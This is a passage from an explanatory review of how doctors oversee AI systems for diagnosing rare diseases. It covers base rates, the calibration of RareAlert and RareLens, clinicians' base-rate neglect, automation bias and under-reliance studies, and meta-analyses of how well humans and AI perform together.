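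The peer-reviewed version appeared in *Science* in October 2026. According to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, it compared MAI-DxO with general physicians who used textbooks and the internet. MAI-DxO solved 83% of the cases, physicians with these aids solved 36%, and physicians without them solved 22%, according to a Korean news report, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). Using references thus narrowed the 61-point gap by 14 points. On a second set of cases, from emergency admissions in the United States, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

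The remaining 47 points on the journal cases do not measure the advantage of pooling cases. The journal cases come from many branches of medicine, with diagnoses ranging from rare disorders to Covid-19 pneumonia. A generalist might miss one because the disease is rare, because it belongs to another specialty, or because the presentation is misleading. 박 also relays the technology site TechCrunch's objection that hospitals would normally give such cases to specialists or to a team.

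A single generalist is a fair comparison for a system used in a clinic with no specialists nearby, because the generalist is the realistic alternative. For oversight in a hospital, a team is the better comparison, because a doctor who doubts a model's answer can ask a colleague. If five doctors each solved 36% of cases and their successes were independent, at least one of them would have the right answer in 1 − 0.64⁵, or about 89%, of cases, which is more than MAI-DxO's 83%.

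A real team of generalists would do worse than the calculation suggests, because hard cases tend to be hard for everyone and the team must also recognise which member is right. Specialists from different fields would probably fail on fewer of the same cases. The calculation shows that single doctors' scores are a poor guide to how a team would do, but not that a hospital team would beat the tool. KSL reports that Microsoft and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston will next test how well the tool sorts patients by urgency in emergency waiting rooms, which may not settle the question either.

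### What RareSeek-R1 learned from hospital records

RareSeek-R1 offers more direct evidence of what a large collection of patients can add, because its developers trained it on one. Yang and colleagues trained a version of the DeepSeek-R1 reasoning model on 149,341 texts about rare diseases, including 48,852 hospital records of patients with a definite diagnosis and 30,101 published case reports. The rest were medical texts, guidelines and artificial cases. The researchers then trained the model on 17,477 worked examples of diagnostic reasoning and connected it to a database that links gene variants, genes, features and diseases.

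Several other language models also went through the two training stages, and their results show roughly what each stage contributes. The table gives the average improvement in accuracy.

| Test cases | After the texts | Further gain from worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Records from the same hospitals as the training data | 11.8% | 9.5% |
| Records from other hospitals | 9.6% | 7.9% |
| Public cases, mostly lists of features | 4.4% | 3.9% |

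The first and second columns don't neatly separate the advantages of pooling and reasoning. The first-stage texts include guidelines, which any doctor can read, and the second-stage worked examples teach facts about diseases as well as ways to reason. The table shows that training on a large medical collection can help at hospitals that contributed nothing to it. The slightly larger gain at the hospitals that did contribute may reflect their mix of diseases or the way their doctors write notes.

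RareSeek-R1 ranked the right disease first in 71.9% of 283 records from other hospitals, compared with 57.8% for GPT-5, a general model. On the public cases its lead was much smaller, 39.2% against 35.3%, and within the margins of error. The extra training seems to have been most useful where the model could read a full record, so some of its lead may come from learning to find the relevant details in long, untidy notes rather than from knowing more cases.

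Yang and colleagues also compared RareSeek-R1 with experienced physicians and found that it performed about as well as they did, even though it was trained on nearly 49,000 rare disease records, more than any clinician could work through in a career. Training on many more cases therefore does not guarantee a large advantage over specialists. Specialists may already know the more common diseases in the pool well, and even a large pool may contain only a few patients with the rarest ones.

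Developers can also pool expertise without pooling many patients. The diagnostic agent for the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American research programme for patients whose illness other doctors could not explain, learned from experts' reasoning. If such an agent beat each expert individually, it could be doing what Abreu and colleagues call selection, using one expert's method for one case and another's for the next. The agent would not need to have seen more cases than the experts, and the expert whose method it used should be able to follow and judge its reasoning.

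## What an overseer without base rates can and cannot judge

A diagnosis rests on findings about the patient, the weight of each finding, the base rate of the disease and, usually, an explanation of how the disease causes the findings. A specialist who has never seen the disease can check some of these much better than others.

### Checking the parts of a diagnosis

The specialist can check the findings about as well as anyone, by examining the patient, rereading the notes or repeating a blood test. These checks can catch errors and turn up findings the model lacked, including any that a program such as DeepRare dropped.

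The weight of a finding is its likelihood ratio, which is the rate of the finding in people with the disease divided by its rate in people without the disease. The specialist can check the second rate, having spent a career among people without the disease, and may know it well. The first rate has to come from patients the specialist has never met.

How often a finding occurs in people without the disease also limits its likelihood ratio. A finding can't occur in more than 100% of patients with a disease, so if it occurs in 5% of other patients, its ratio is at most 100 ÷ 5, or 20. A model that gives it a ratio of 200 is wrong, whatever the disease. A doctor could catch DeepRare's mistake with antinuclear antibodies this way. The other patients must be comparable, though, since a marker that is rare in the general population may be common in a muscle clinic. This limit also doesn't apply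 to how strongly a missing finding can count against a disease. If every patient with the disease has a sign, its absence rules the disease out, but the specialist can't tell from experience whether every patient has it.

The specialist can check each step of a causal explanation. *A Versatile AI Agent for Rare Disease Diagnosis and Risk Gene Prioritization* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a case solved by the diagnostic system Hygieia. The patient had several bent joints, and the patient's file listed the gene TTN. Hygieia diagnosed distal arthrogryposis type 10, partly because TTN mutations can cause disorders of this kind. A geneticist can look up that connection, but it doesn't show how many people without the disease also carry a TTN variant, so the geneticist can't tell from it how much the variant should count.

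Causal checks are better at refuting a diagnosis than at confirming it. If a disease supposedly weakens muscle because a protein is missing, and a biopsy finds plenty of the protein, the explanation fails. If every step in the explanation holds, the disease is possible, but so are other diseases with equally sound explanations.

The base rate is the hardest part to check, because it is a fact about other patients. The specialist's own record is less help than it seems, because it leaves out any cases the specialist failed to recognise. Suppose that 1 in 5 patients with a certain clinical picture has the disease. The chance that 15 such patients in a row are all free of it is 0.8¹⁵, or about 3.5%, so a specialist who has seen 15 of them and never diagnosed the disease seems to have good evidence that it is rarer than 1 in 5. But the record would look the same if three of the 15 had the disease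 and went home with another diagnosis. No specialist had a recorded case of the frameshift form of Kyra's disease before 2016, when researchers first described it.

### A fifty-fold disagreement

Suppose a patient's findings have a combined likelihood ratio of 20 and the model starts from prior odds of 1 to 4 for a disease. The posterior odds are 20 to 4, or 5 to 1, a probability of 83%, and the model's diagnosis is correct. The overseer agrees about every finding and its weight but thinks the disease is much rarer, with prior odds of 1 to 200. The same findings then give odds of 20 to 200, or 1 to 10, a probability of 9%, so the overseer rejects a correct diagnosis despite making no mistake about the patient.

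The two sets of posterior odds differ by a factor of 50, exactly as the prior odds do. Because Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, any error in the base rate passes into the posterior odds in full. More evidence doesn't reduce the factor, but with enough of it the factor stops mattering:

| Combined likelihood ratio | Model (prior odds 1 to 4) | Overseer (prior odds 1 to 200) |
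|---|---|---|
| 20 | 83% | 9% |
| 400 | 99% | 67% |
| 8,000 | 99.95% | 98% |

A wrong base rate therefore does most harm when the evidence is moderately strong, and little once a confirmatory test has settled the question.

The model and the overseer may be using base rates for different groups of patients. For example, the disease might affect 1 in 201 of all patients who come to the clinic, but 1 in 5 of those whose routine tests found nothing. Both base rates would then be correct, but the second is the right one for a patient whose routine tests found nothing, as long as nobody counts those negative tests again as evidence. An overseer who has seen no cases can still ask which patients a base rate describes.

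The overseer also doesn't need the exact rate. With a likelihood ratio of 20, the disease is more likely than not if it affects more than 1 in 21 comparable patients. A colleague at a referral centre may know whether it does without knowing the precise figure. Acting may also be justified at much less than an even chance. If a 10% probability were enough to justify a biopsy, the overseer's 9% would fall just short, and the two would nearly agree on what to do despite their fifty-fold disagreement.

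### When the model has the wrong base rate

The model was right in that example, but a model can also start from the wrong base rate. RareAlert is a screening tool that estimates whether a patient has any rare disease, using only the patient's history, physical examination and basic details such as age. *RareLens* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which is by a different team from the one behind RareArena, reports a test of RareAlert on 31,505 cases. The tool had a sensitivity of 77.8%, a specificity of 93.5% and a positive predictive value of 81.8%, so about four in five of its alerts were correct.

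About 27% of the cases in the RareAlert dataset were rare diseases, while the paper cites an estimate of 3.5% to 5.9% for the population. RareAlert is designed for every patient at a first visit, so the base rate in use would probably be closer to the population figure. The table shows what the same sensitivity and specificity would produce among 10,000 patients.

| | Test data (27.2%) | Population, high estimate (5.9%) | Population, low estimate (3.5%) |
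|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a rare disease | 2,720 | 590 | 350 |
| Correct alerts | 2,116 | 459 | 272 |
| False alarms | 473 | 612 | 627 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 82% | 43% | 30% |

An alert that is right 30% of the time could still be very useful at a first visit. The danger is that a doctor would think it is right 82% of the time. *RareAlert* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper on the tool, presents the high positive predictive value as a way to limit unnecessary investigations, but at population rates most alerts would be false alarms. The paper does call for recalibration at each site.

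The recalculated figures are uncertain. Many people with a rare disease already have a diagnosis and don't need screening, which lowers the relevant base rate, but sick people also see doctors more often, which raises it. Sensitivity and specificity may change too, because the cases came from published reports and the records of one medical centre. A rare disease may be harder to spot from early, vague signs than in the cases doctors chose to publish, but a family doctor's patients with minor complaints may be easier to clear than hospital patients. If specificity rose to 99%, about 74% of alerts would be correct even at the lowest base rate.

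In 1955 the psychologists Paul Meehl and Albert Rosen pointed out that when a condition is rare enough, a valid test can produce more errors than assuming that nobody has it. RareAlert could be an example. At a base rate of 3.5%, it would classify about 93% of patients correctly, while a clinic that never suspected a rare disease would be right for 96.5%. But the clinic would miss every patient who had one. The number of errors is therefore a poor basis for choosing between RareAlert and never suspecting a rare disease, unless a missed disease is no worse than a false alarm.

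Choosing an alert threshold also means judging how many false alarms are as bad as one missed case. Chen and colleagues used the Youden index, which picks the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity and ignores the base rate. At a base rate of 3.5%, there are about 28 people without the disease for each person who has it, and the rule minimises total harm only if one missed case is as bad as about 28 false alarms. In the test data, that number is about 2.7. An overseer may well accept 28 unnecessary referrals to find one more case of a rare disease, but should make that decision knowingly. Chen and colleagues say that clinics can adapt the threshold to local resources and to the balance they want between missed cases and unnecessary referrals.

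### Correcting the base rate

If a model gives a probability and someone knows the base rate in the data behind it, correcting for a different population is simple:

corrected odds = model's odds × (local prior odds ÷ prior odds in the model's data)

The RareAlert data contain 42,836 rare cases and 114,689 others, so the prior odds of a rare case are about 0.37 to 1. At a base rate of 3.5%, they are about 0.036 to 1. Correcting for this difference divides the model's odds by about ten, so a score of 80%, or 4 to 1, becomes about 0.39 to 1, or 28%.

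The correction works only if a score of 80% meant an 80% chance of a rare disease in the original data. It also assumes that patients with a rare disease look the same at the clinic as in the original data, and that patients without one do too. If either group differs, changing the base rate alone will not fix the scores.

RareAlert's main accuracy measure, an area under the curve of 0.917, doesn't reveal the problem. It means that if we pick one patient with a rare disease and one without at random, the tool gives the first a higher score about 92% of the time. That figure doesn't depend on how many patients of each kind there are. It also stays the same after the correction, which lowers every score without changing their order.

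The overseer may know the local base rate better than the model does. A clinic can count how many of its referred patients turned out to have a rare disease, and its doctors know which patients other hospitals have already screened. *Leveraging clinical intuition to improve accuracy of phenotype-driven prioritization* (Beckwith, Danis and colleagues, 2024) describes ClintLR, a tool that uses this kind of knowledge. It extends LIRICAL, a program that ranks genetic diseases by likelihood ratios. LIRICAL gives each of 8,297 diseases the same prior probability, and according to the paper most similar software does much the same. But a disease that affects 1 in 2,000 people is 500 times as common as one that affects 1 in a million, so equal priors can be badly wrong.

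With ClintLR, a doctor can raise the prior for a group of diseases. If there are N diseases and the doctor suspects a group of k of them, each disease in the group gets the prior

(1 + a) ÷ (k(1 + a) + N − k)

where a is the strength of the suspicion. When a is 5 and the group is small, each prior rises about sixfold, from 0.012% to 0.072%. On 787 published cases, this moved the correct disease up the list on average at every strength tested. The gain was slightly larger when the doctor's suspicion was narrow, such as the 22 forms of Bardet-Biedl syndrome, than when it covered a broad family of diseases.

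In these simulations, however, the suspected group always contained the correct disease. Raising that group's prior can't push the correct disease down the list, so the simulations could show only how much a correct suspicion helps. Beckwith and colleagues warn that a wrong suspicion can lower the correct diagnosis in the ranking, and they recommend trying several settings, including zero.

ClintLR also shows the likelihood ratio of each finding as a separate bar, green for findings that support the disease and red for those that count against it. This format suits an overseer, who can question the weight of one finding or change the base rate without accepting or rejecting the whole answer.

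### Telling rare diseases from common ones

Liu and colleagues write that even advanced models for rare disease diagnosis "cannot distinguish between common and rare diseases". Their evidence is one failed case from DeepRare rather than a measured error rate. They also report data-processing bugs in DeepRare's public interface, so the case is weak evidence of how often such models confuse the two.

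The concern is still reasonable, since DeepRare's case bank contains only patients with rare diseases. Tests that include only rare diseases don't reveal the problem, because they don't penalize a system for always naming a rare disease. *Rare Disease Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models at Scale* (2025) acknowledges that one of its models, which proposes only rare diseases, would probably produce too many rare diagnoses if used alone. Its system therefore uses a general language model to weigh those suggestions against other possibilities.

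Hygieia instead sorts patients before diagnosing them. A classifier compares each new case with earlier ones and predicts whether the disease is common or rare. If it predicts a common disease, a language model answers directly. For a rare one, the system also searches the literature, looks for similar patients and has a second model check the answer. Liu and colleagues found that their classifier sorted cases much more accurately than a language model prompted to do so.

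The classifier still needs a sensible base rate. If it learned from a collection with far more rare diseases than a family practice sees, it may flag too many patients for rare diseases. Even a family doctor who has never seen any of these diseases is well placed to notice this, because the doctor knows how often the same complaint has an ordinary cause.

### How doctors use base rates

Doctors often get base rates wrong even for common conditions. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) surveyed 553 primary care practitioners in the United States, most of them doctors. They gave the practitioners short descriptions of patients and asked for the probability of disease before and after a test. The table compares the median answers with the published evidence.

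| Condition | Before test: evidence | Before test: answer | After positive test: evidence | After positive test: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 25–42% | 80% | 46–65% | 95% |
| Breast cancer | 0.2–0.3% | 5% | 3–9% | 50% |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart | 1–4.4% | 10% | 2–11% | 70% |
| Urinary tract infection | 0–1% | 20% | 0–8.3% | 80% |

Morgan and colleagues calculated the likelihood ratio implied by each person's two answers. For a positive mammogram, the median was 44, compared with 13 to 33 in the evidence. That error matters much less than the one in the base rate. Starting from the correct base rate and using the exaggerated ratio of 44 gives a probability of about 8% to 12%, close to the evidence, while starting from 5% and using the correct ratio gives about 41% to 63%.

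On the heart test, by contrast, respondents' median ratio was 21, while the evidence supports only 2 to 2.7, so they badly overestimated the weight of a familiar test. We therefore can't assume that an overseer can check weights, even for routine tests.

Morgan and colleagues also asked about an imaginary disease that affects 1 in 1,000 people. The test detects every case and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people it would flag one who has the disease and about 50 who don't, so someone who tests positive has about a 2% chance of having the disease. The median answer was 95%. The question supplied the base rate, but most respondents made little or no use of it, which is called base-rate neglect.

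In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* (2024), Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues asked 414 family physicians in Istanbul the same kind of question and also got a median of 95%. The median estimate for cervical cancer before any test was 5%, about 500 times the evidence-based 0.01%. Ataç and colleagues note that these doctors usually lack up-to-date prevalence figures for major diseases. They think regular information from the health ministry may explain why the estimates for Covid-19 were better. But the correct answer after a positive Covid test was 95%, which left little room to overestimate.

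Experience may help a little. In *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026) gave eight such problems to 30 physicians and 56 students and scored their answers and confidence. The physicians did not do significantly better than the students. The 19 specialists and senior physicians did better than the 11 residents, but the groups were small, and Hefter and colleagues point out that stronger analytical thinkers may be more likely to reach senior posts. Even in the senior group, most answers to seven of the eight problems were wrong.

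In these surveys, doctors usually overestimated the probability of disease, whereas the overseer in the fifty-fold example underestimated it. This may be because each survey question named a disease. When Chen and colleagues asked physicians to screen patients without AI, the physicians flagged only 37% of those with rare diseases. This could be partly because 29% of the test patients had a rare disease, so physicians who raised alerts as seldom as in ordinary practice would have missed many. A doctor may therefore underestimate the probability of a rare disease that nobody has mentioned, then overestimate it once a model has named the disease.

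### Natural frequencies

The best-known remedy for base-rate neglect is to replace percentages with counts of people, called natural frequencies. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* credits Gigerenzer and Hoffrage with showing in 1995 that natural frequencies make base-rate problems easier. For example, a doctor reads that 10 of 1,000 women have breast cancer and that 9 of those 10 have a positive mammogram, instead of reading a prevalence of 1% and a sensitivity of 90%. Each count then reflects the base rate, which makes it harder to ignore. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* reports that clinicians in Hoffrage and Gigerenzer's research got the right answer only 10% of the time with ordinary percentages.

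Natural frequencies help people calculate the positive predictive value, but most still get it wrong. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* (Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese, 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which 76% of participants could not calculate it correctly. In the paper's own trial, 329 medical and psychology students solved problems in two formats, natural frequencies and odds with likelihood ratios.

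| Correct answers | Natural frequencies | Odds and likelihood ratios |
|---|---|---|
| After one positive test | 36.2% | 21.6% |
| After two positive tests | 4.9% | 10.6% |

The second row is closer to rare disease diagnosis, which usually combines several findings. A second test requires one more multiplication with odds, but with natural frequencies the students had to convert its error rates into percentages and apply them to new groups of people. Only 12 of the 119 students who solved the one-test problem with natural frequencies also solved the two-test problem that way. Success rates were so low in both formats that software should do the calculation and show the base rate it used.

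Neither format can supply a base rate that the overseer doesn't know. The overseer in the fifty-fold example, using natural frequencies, believes that there are 5 patients with the disease for every 1,000 without it. If all 5 have the findings, and so do 50 of the other 1,000, the overseer concludes that 5 of the 55 patients with the findings, or 9%, have the disease. The calculation is clear and correct, but there are really 250 patients with the disease for every 1,000 without it, so the answer should be 250 of 300, or 83%.

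## What happens when doctors review a model's answers

A doctor who doesn't know how common a disease is must still accept or reject a model's diagnosis of it. The doctor may accept a wrong answer, which is called automation bias, or reject or ignore a right one, which is called under-reliance.

A doctor who tries to reject fewer of a model's right answers can easily accept more of its wrong ones, and vice versa. Suppose a doctor and a model disagree about 100 patients, and the model is right in 80 cases and the doctor in the other 20. If the doctor can't tell which answers are right and follows the model half the time, they will reject 40 right answers and accept 10 wrong ones. If they follow the model 90% of the time, they will reject only 8 right answers but accept 18 wrong ones. To reduce both errors at once, the doctor has to get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which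 is hard when the model's advantage comes from cases the doctor has never seen.

### Following wrong answers

Researchers usually measure automation bias by planting errors in a system's advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a grade for each image. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct grade.

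| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years in practice according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, still got most of these mammograms wrong. But the table compares only good advice with bad advice and has no results for doctors working without advice, so good suggestions may account for part of the gap. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, adds that the AI's error rate was far higher than in systems that hospitals use and that no patient's care depended on the grades.

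Without a comparison group that gets no advice, researchers can mistake an ordinary error for automation bias. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, included such a group. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant made suggestions in every consultation, but the doctors could see them in only some. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they could not. Doctors who could not see it presumably made the same error because the symptoms pointed to the wrong diagnosis. The 17-point difference may be automation bias, but it was not statistically significant. Overall, the assistant helped. One of the doctor's three diagnoses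 was correct in 74.6% of consultations with visible suggestions, compared with 62.3% without them.

Training does not reliably prevent automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. Half the physicians got unaltered recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

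Physicians who received unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy, while those whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, accuracy on those cases fell by about 28 points. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether doctors without it would have done even worse.

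Doctors may be misled as easily by a respected colleague as by an AI system. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by about the same amount in both cases.

A system can also mislead by leaving something out. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten British breast-screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, as they examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. The readers also looked at these images less often and more briefly, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Yet they coped well with false alarms, according to Diagnostic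 Imaging (2026). False alarms may be easier to catch than missed cancers because a false prompt gives the reader a particular spot to inspect and dismiss.

A list of candidate diagnoses that leaves out the right disease is like a missing prompt. It doesn't harm a doctor who would never have thought of the disease, but a doctor who vaguely suspected it might drop the idea.

Less experienced readers sometimes accept an AI's false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans, some of which carried false AI findings. For the scans with false findings, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. The groups were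 tiny, but the effect is in the same direction as in Dratsch and colleagues' results.

If experience protects doctors against wrong advice, it protects them less when the model's advantage comes from pooling cases they haven't seen. A neurologist with 30 years in practice who has never seen the HSPB8 form of myopathy is a beginner with that disease. But the neurologist still knows what healthy muscle looks like and can use that knowledge to reject some wrong answers.

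### Explanations

Developers often add explanations to help reviewers catch mistakes, and in some settings this works. In *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI assisted mammography interpretation*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, with AI, and with AI plus a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the AI. In cases the researchers had chosen so that the AI would conflict with the evidence, automation bias occurred 36.1% of the time with AI alone and about 17% with the map added.

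But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Sánchez notes that many explanations are approximations that a separate method computes after the model has made its prediction. They may not match how the model reached its answer, and different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same answer.

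When a model highlights a region on a mammogram, the radiologist can look at that region again. But when it explains that certain findings are typical of a very rare disease, a doctor who has never seen the disease can't check the claim from experience. According to the medical education review, people defer to a system more as its answers become harder to check. We should therefore expect explanations to help most with findings and causal steps, and least with frequencies. Frequencies are also where doctors most need help overseeing a model whose advantage comes from pooling cases.

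### Rejecting right answers

When a model is usually right, doctors can do more harm by rejecting its answers than by following them. Chen and colleagues tested this with RareLens, the larger system that includes the RareAlert screening tool. RareLens combines the reasoning of several language models to flag possible rare diseases, diagnose them, propose treatment and predict the outcome. The test involved 23 physicians from ten hospitals and 1,287 cases, 371 of them rare diseases. Physicians with access to RareLens gave their own assessments before seeing its output and could then revise those assessments.

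The table shows the share of the 371 rare cases in which each group was right at every stage up to the one listed.

| Stage | RareLens alone | Physicians with RareLens | Physicians alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as a possible rare disease | 78.4% | 56.9% | 36.9% |
| Diagnosed at the first visit | 52.3% | 32.4% | 7.0% |
| Right at every stage through prognosis | 21.3% | 10.0% | 0.8% |

In numbers of patients, the last row means that RareLens alone got about 79 cases completely right, physicians using it got about 37, and physicians working alone got about 3. RareLens helped the physicians a lot, but they still got fewer than half as many cases completely right as the system did without them.

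Some of the alerts that physicians rejected must have been false alarms. The table leaves out the 916 patients without a rare disease, but overall screening accuracy was between 76.4% and 82.9% in all three groups. Together with the sensitivities in the table, that range implies that RareLens correctly cleared at most about 85% of the patients without a rare disease, while unaided physicians correctly cleared at least 92%. Physicians with RareLens correctly cleared roughly the same share as unaided physicians. Their caution would be more useful in a family practice, where rare diseases are much less common than in this test.

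Caution about false alarms doesn't explain the whole gap. Among the rare cases that each group had flagged, RareLens made the right first-visit diagnosis in 67%, physicians with RareLens in 57% and unaided physicians in 19%. The assisted physicians came much closer to the system at diagnosis than at screening, although the groups had not flagged the same cases. They may have found a named disease easier to use than an alert, which is only a claim about probability, because they could compare the patient with a description of the disease.

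Chen and colleagues also counted how often RareLens led physicians to change their answers for better or worse. At screening, physicians corrected 49.8% of their wrong answers and changed 7.3% of their right answers to wrong ones. If they started with an accuracy of 76.4%, they would have corrected about 118 of every 1,000 answers and made about 56 new errors, a ratio of roughly two to one. This ratio is lower than the percentages suggest because physicians started with many more right answers than wrong ones. At first-visit diagnosis, they corrected 47.4% of their wrong answers and changed 4.8% of their right answers to wrong ones.

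The study did not measure why physicians kept wrong answers after seeing better ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that doctors may distrust algorithms that contradict them or stick to an assessment they have already made. They think both tendencies could matter more in rare diseases, where the most valuable suggestions may also be the most surprising.

A second study makes the under-reliance easier to measure. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, gave 42 orthopaedic physicians 40 short cases, each of a different rare disease. The physicians diagnosed every case, read suggestions from the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, and then diagnosed the cases again. The model alone was right in 36 of the 40 cases (90%). After reading its suggestions, senior physicians improved from 58.7% to 83.3% and less senior ones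 from 42.2% to 68.8%, so both groups were still less accurate than the model alone.

Each physician answered each case twice, which makes 1,680 pairs of answers:

| Before and after seeing the suggestions | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Right both times | 808 |
| Wrong, then right | 435 |
| Wrong both times | 437 |
| Right, then wrong | 0 |

The model's main diagnosis was wrong in only four cases, which account for 168 pairs. So in at least 269 of the 437 pairs that stayed wrong, the model's main diagnosis was right and on the screen, but the physician still gave a different answer. Some of those answers may have been nearly right, since Li and colleagues marked a diagnosis wrong if it was too broad.

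No physician abandoned a right answer for a wrong one, which is surprising given the mammography experiments. Li and colleagues had warned the physicians that the suggestions might be wrong. The four cases the model got wrong were probably hard for physicians too, so the physicians may have started with few right answers on them. The physicians also did both rounds on the same day and could remember their first answers, which may have made them reluctant to change any answer, right or wrong.

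Goh and colleagues had found a similar gap between a model and the physicians using it, in a trial of general diagnosis that Sánchez reviews. Fifty physicians worked through written cases using ordinary reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians wrote their own prompts, so the gap may be partly due to weaker prompts and not only to physicians rejecting the model's answers.

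### When the model is the stronger partner

This pattern also appears outside medicine. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each comparison as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores (the standard deviation), with a correction for small samples.

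Overall, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). The combination outperformed both partners when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks. The table shows two of them.

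| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate at identifying birds and spotting fake reviews. People who knew birds well enough to beat the AI could apparently also tell when to trust it, and together they were more accurate than either alone. People were little better than chance at spotting fake reviews, and their corrections made the AI's answers four percentage points less accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, but few of the experiments measured how people made that judgment.

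If they are right, a doctor reviewing a model that does better because it pools cases is in the same position as the people reading hotel reviews. The doctor knows less about the disease than the model does, and so is less able to tell when the model is likely to be wrong. But the ability to judge a diagnosis can differ from the ability to make one, because a doctor can check some answers by examining the patient again.

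More than 95% of the systems in the analysis left the final decision to a person. People and AI each handled a separate part of the task in only three experiments, and the average gain in those was too uncertain to conclude much from.

Newer models have not changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. People and AI did better together when they divided the task. Gains over people alone were larger when the AI gave explanations, although the 2024 analysis had found no significant effect of explanations. Dividing the task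 and giving explanations may not have caused these differences, because the experiments differed in many other ways.

If a hospital must leave the decision to a doctor, the comparison with people alone matters more, and it favours using the model. The comparison with the model alone shows how much of the model's accuracy the hospital loses by having doctors decide.

### Evidence that people can review well

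Outside the laboratory, reviewers have sometimes caught a system's errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which calls to investigate. For a time, a technical fault fed wrong values into the score, so some of the scores staff saw were too high or too low. The researchers later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the staff's decisions.

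When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of the cases in which the correct score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. The results of the investigations supported these choices. Social workers offered services in more than half of the investigated cases whose displayed score was too low, and in 15% of the other investigated cases in this range.

The staff were worse at resisting scores that were too high. They needed a supervisor's approval to decline a case with a very high score, and they investigated 66% of such cases. They still investigated 57% of those whose correct score would not have required approval.

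De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the staff could hear the call and consult the original records, and that they had learned the work before they had the tool. The faulty scores used wrong information about particular families, and the staff could look up the right information. A doctor could catch a similar error if a diagnostic model missed a finding in the notes. But if the model had the wrong base rate, the patient's records would not reveal it.

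How doctors and models work together also matters. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues built a version of GPT-4 that analysed each case separately from the doctor. It then listed where the two agreed and disagreed, and criticised every proposed diagnosis. They randomly assigned 70 American clinicians to see the AI's analysis either before or after giving their own.

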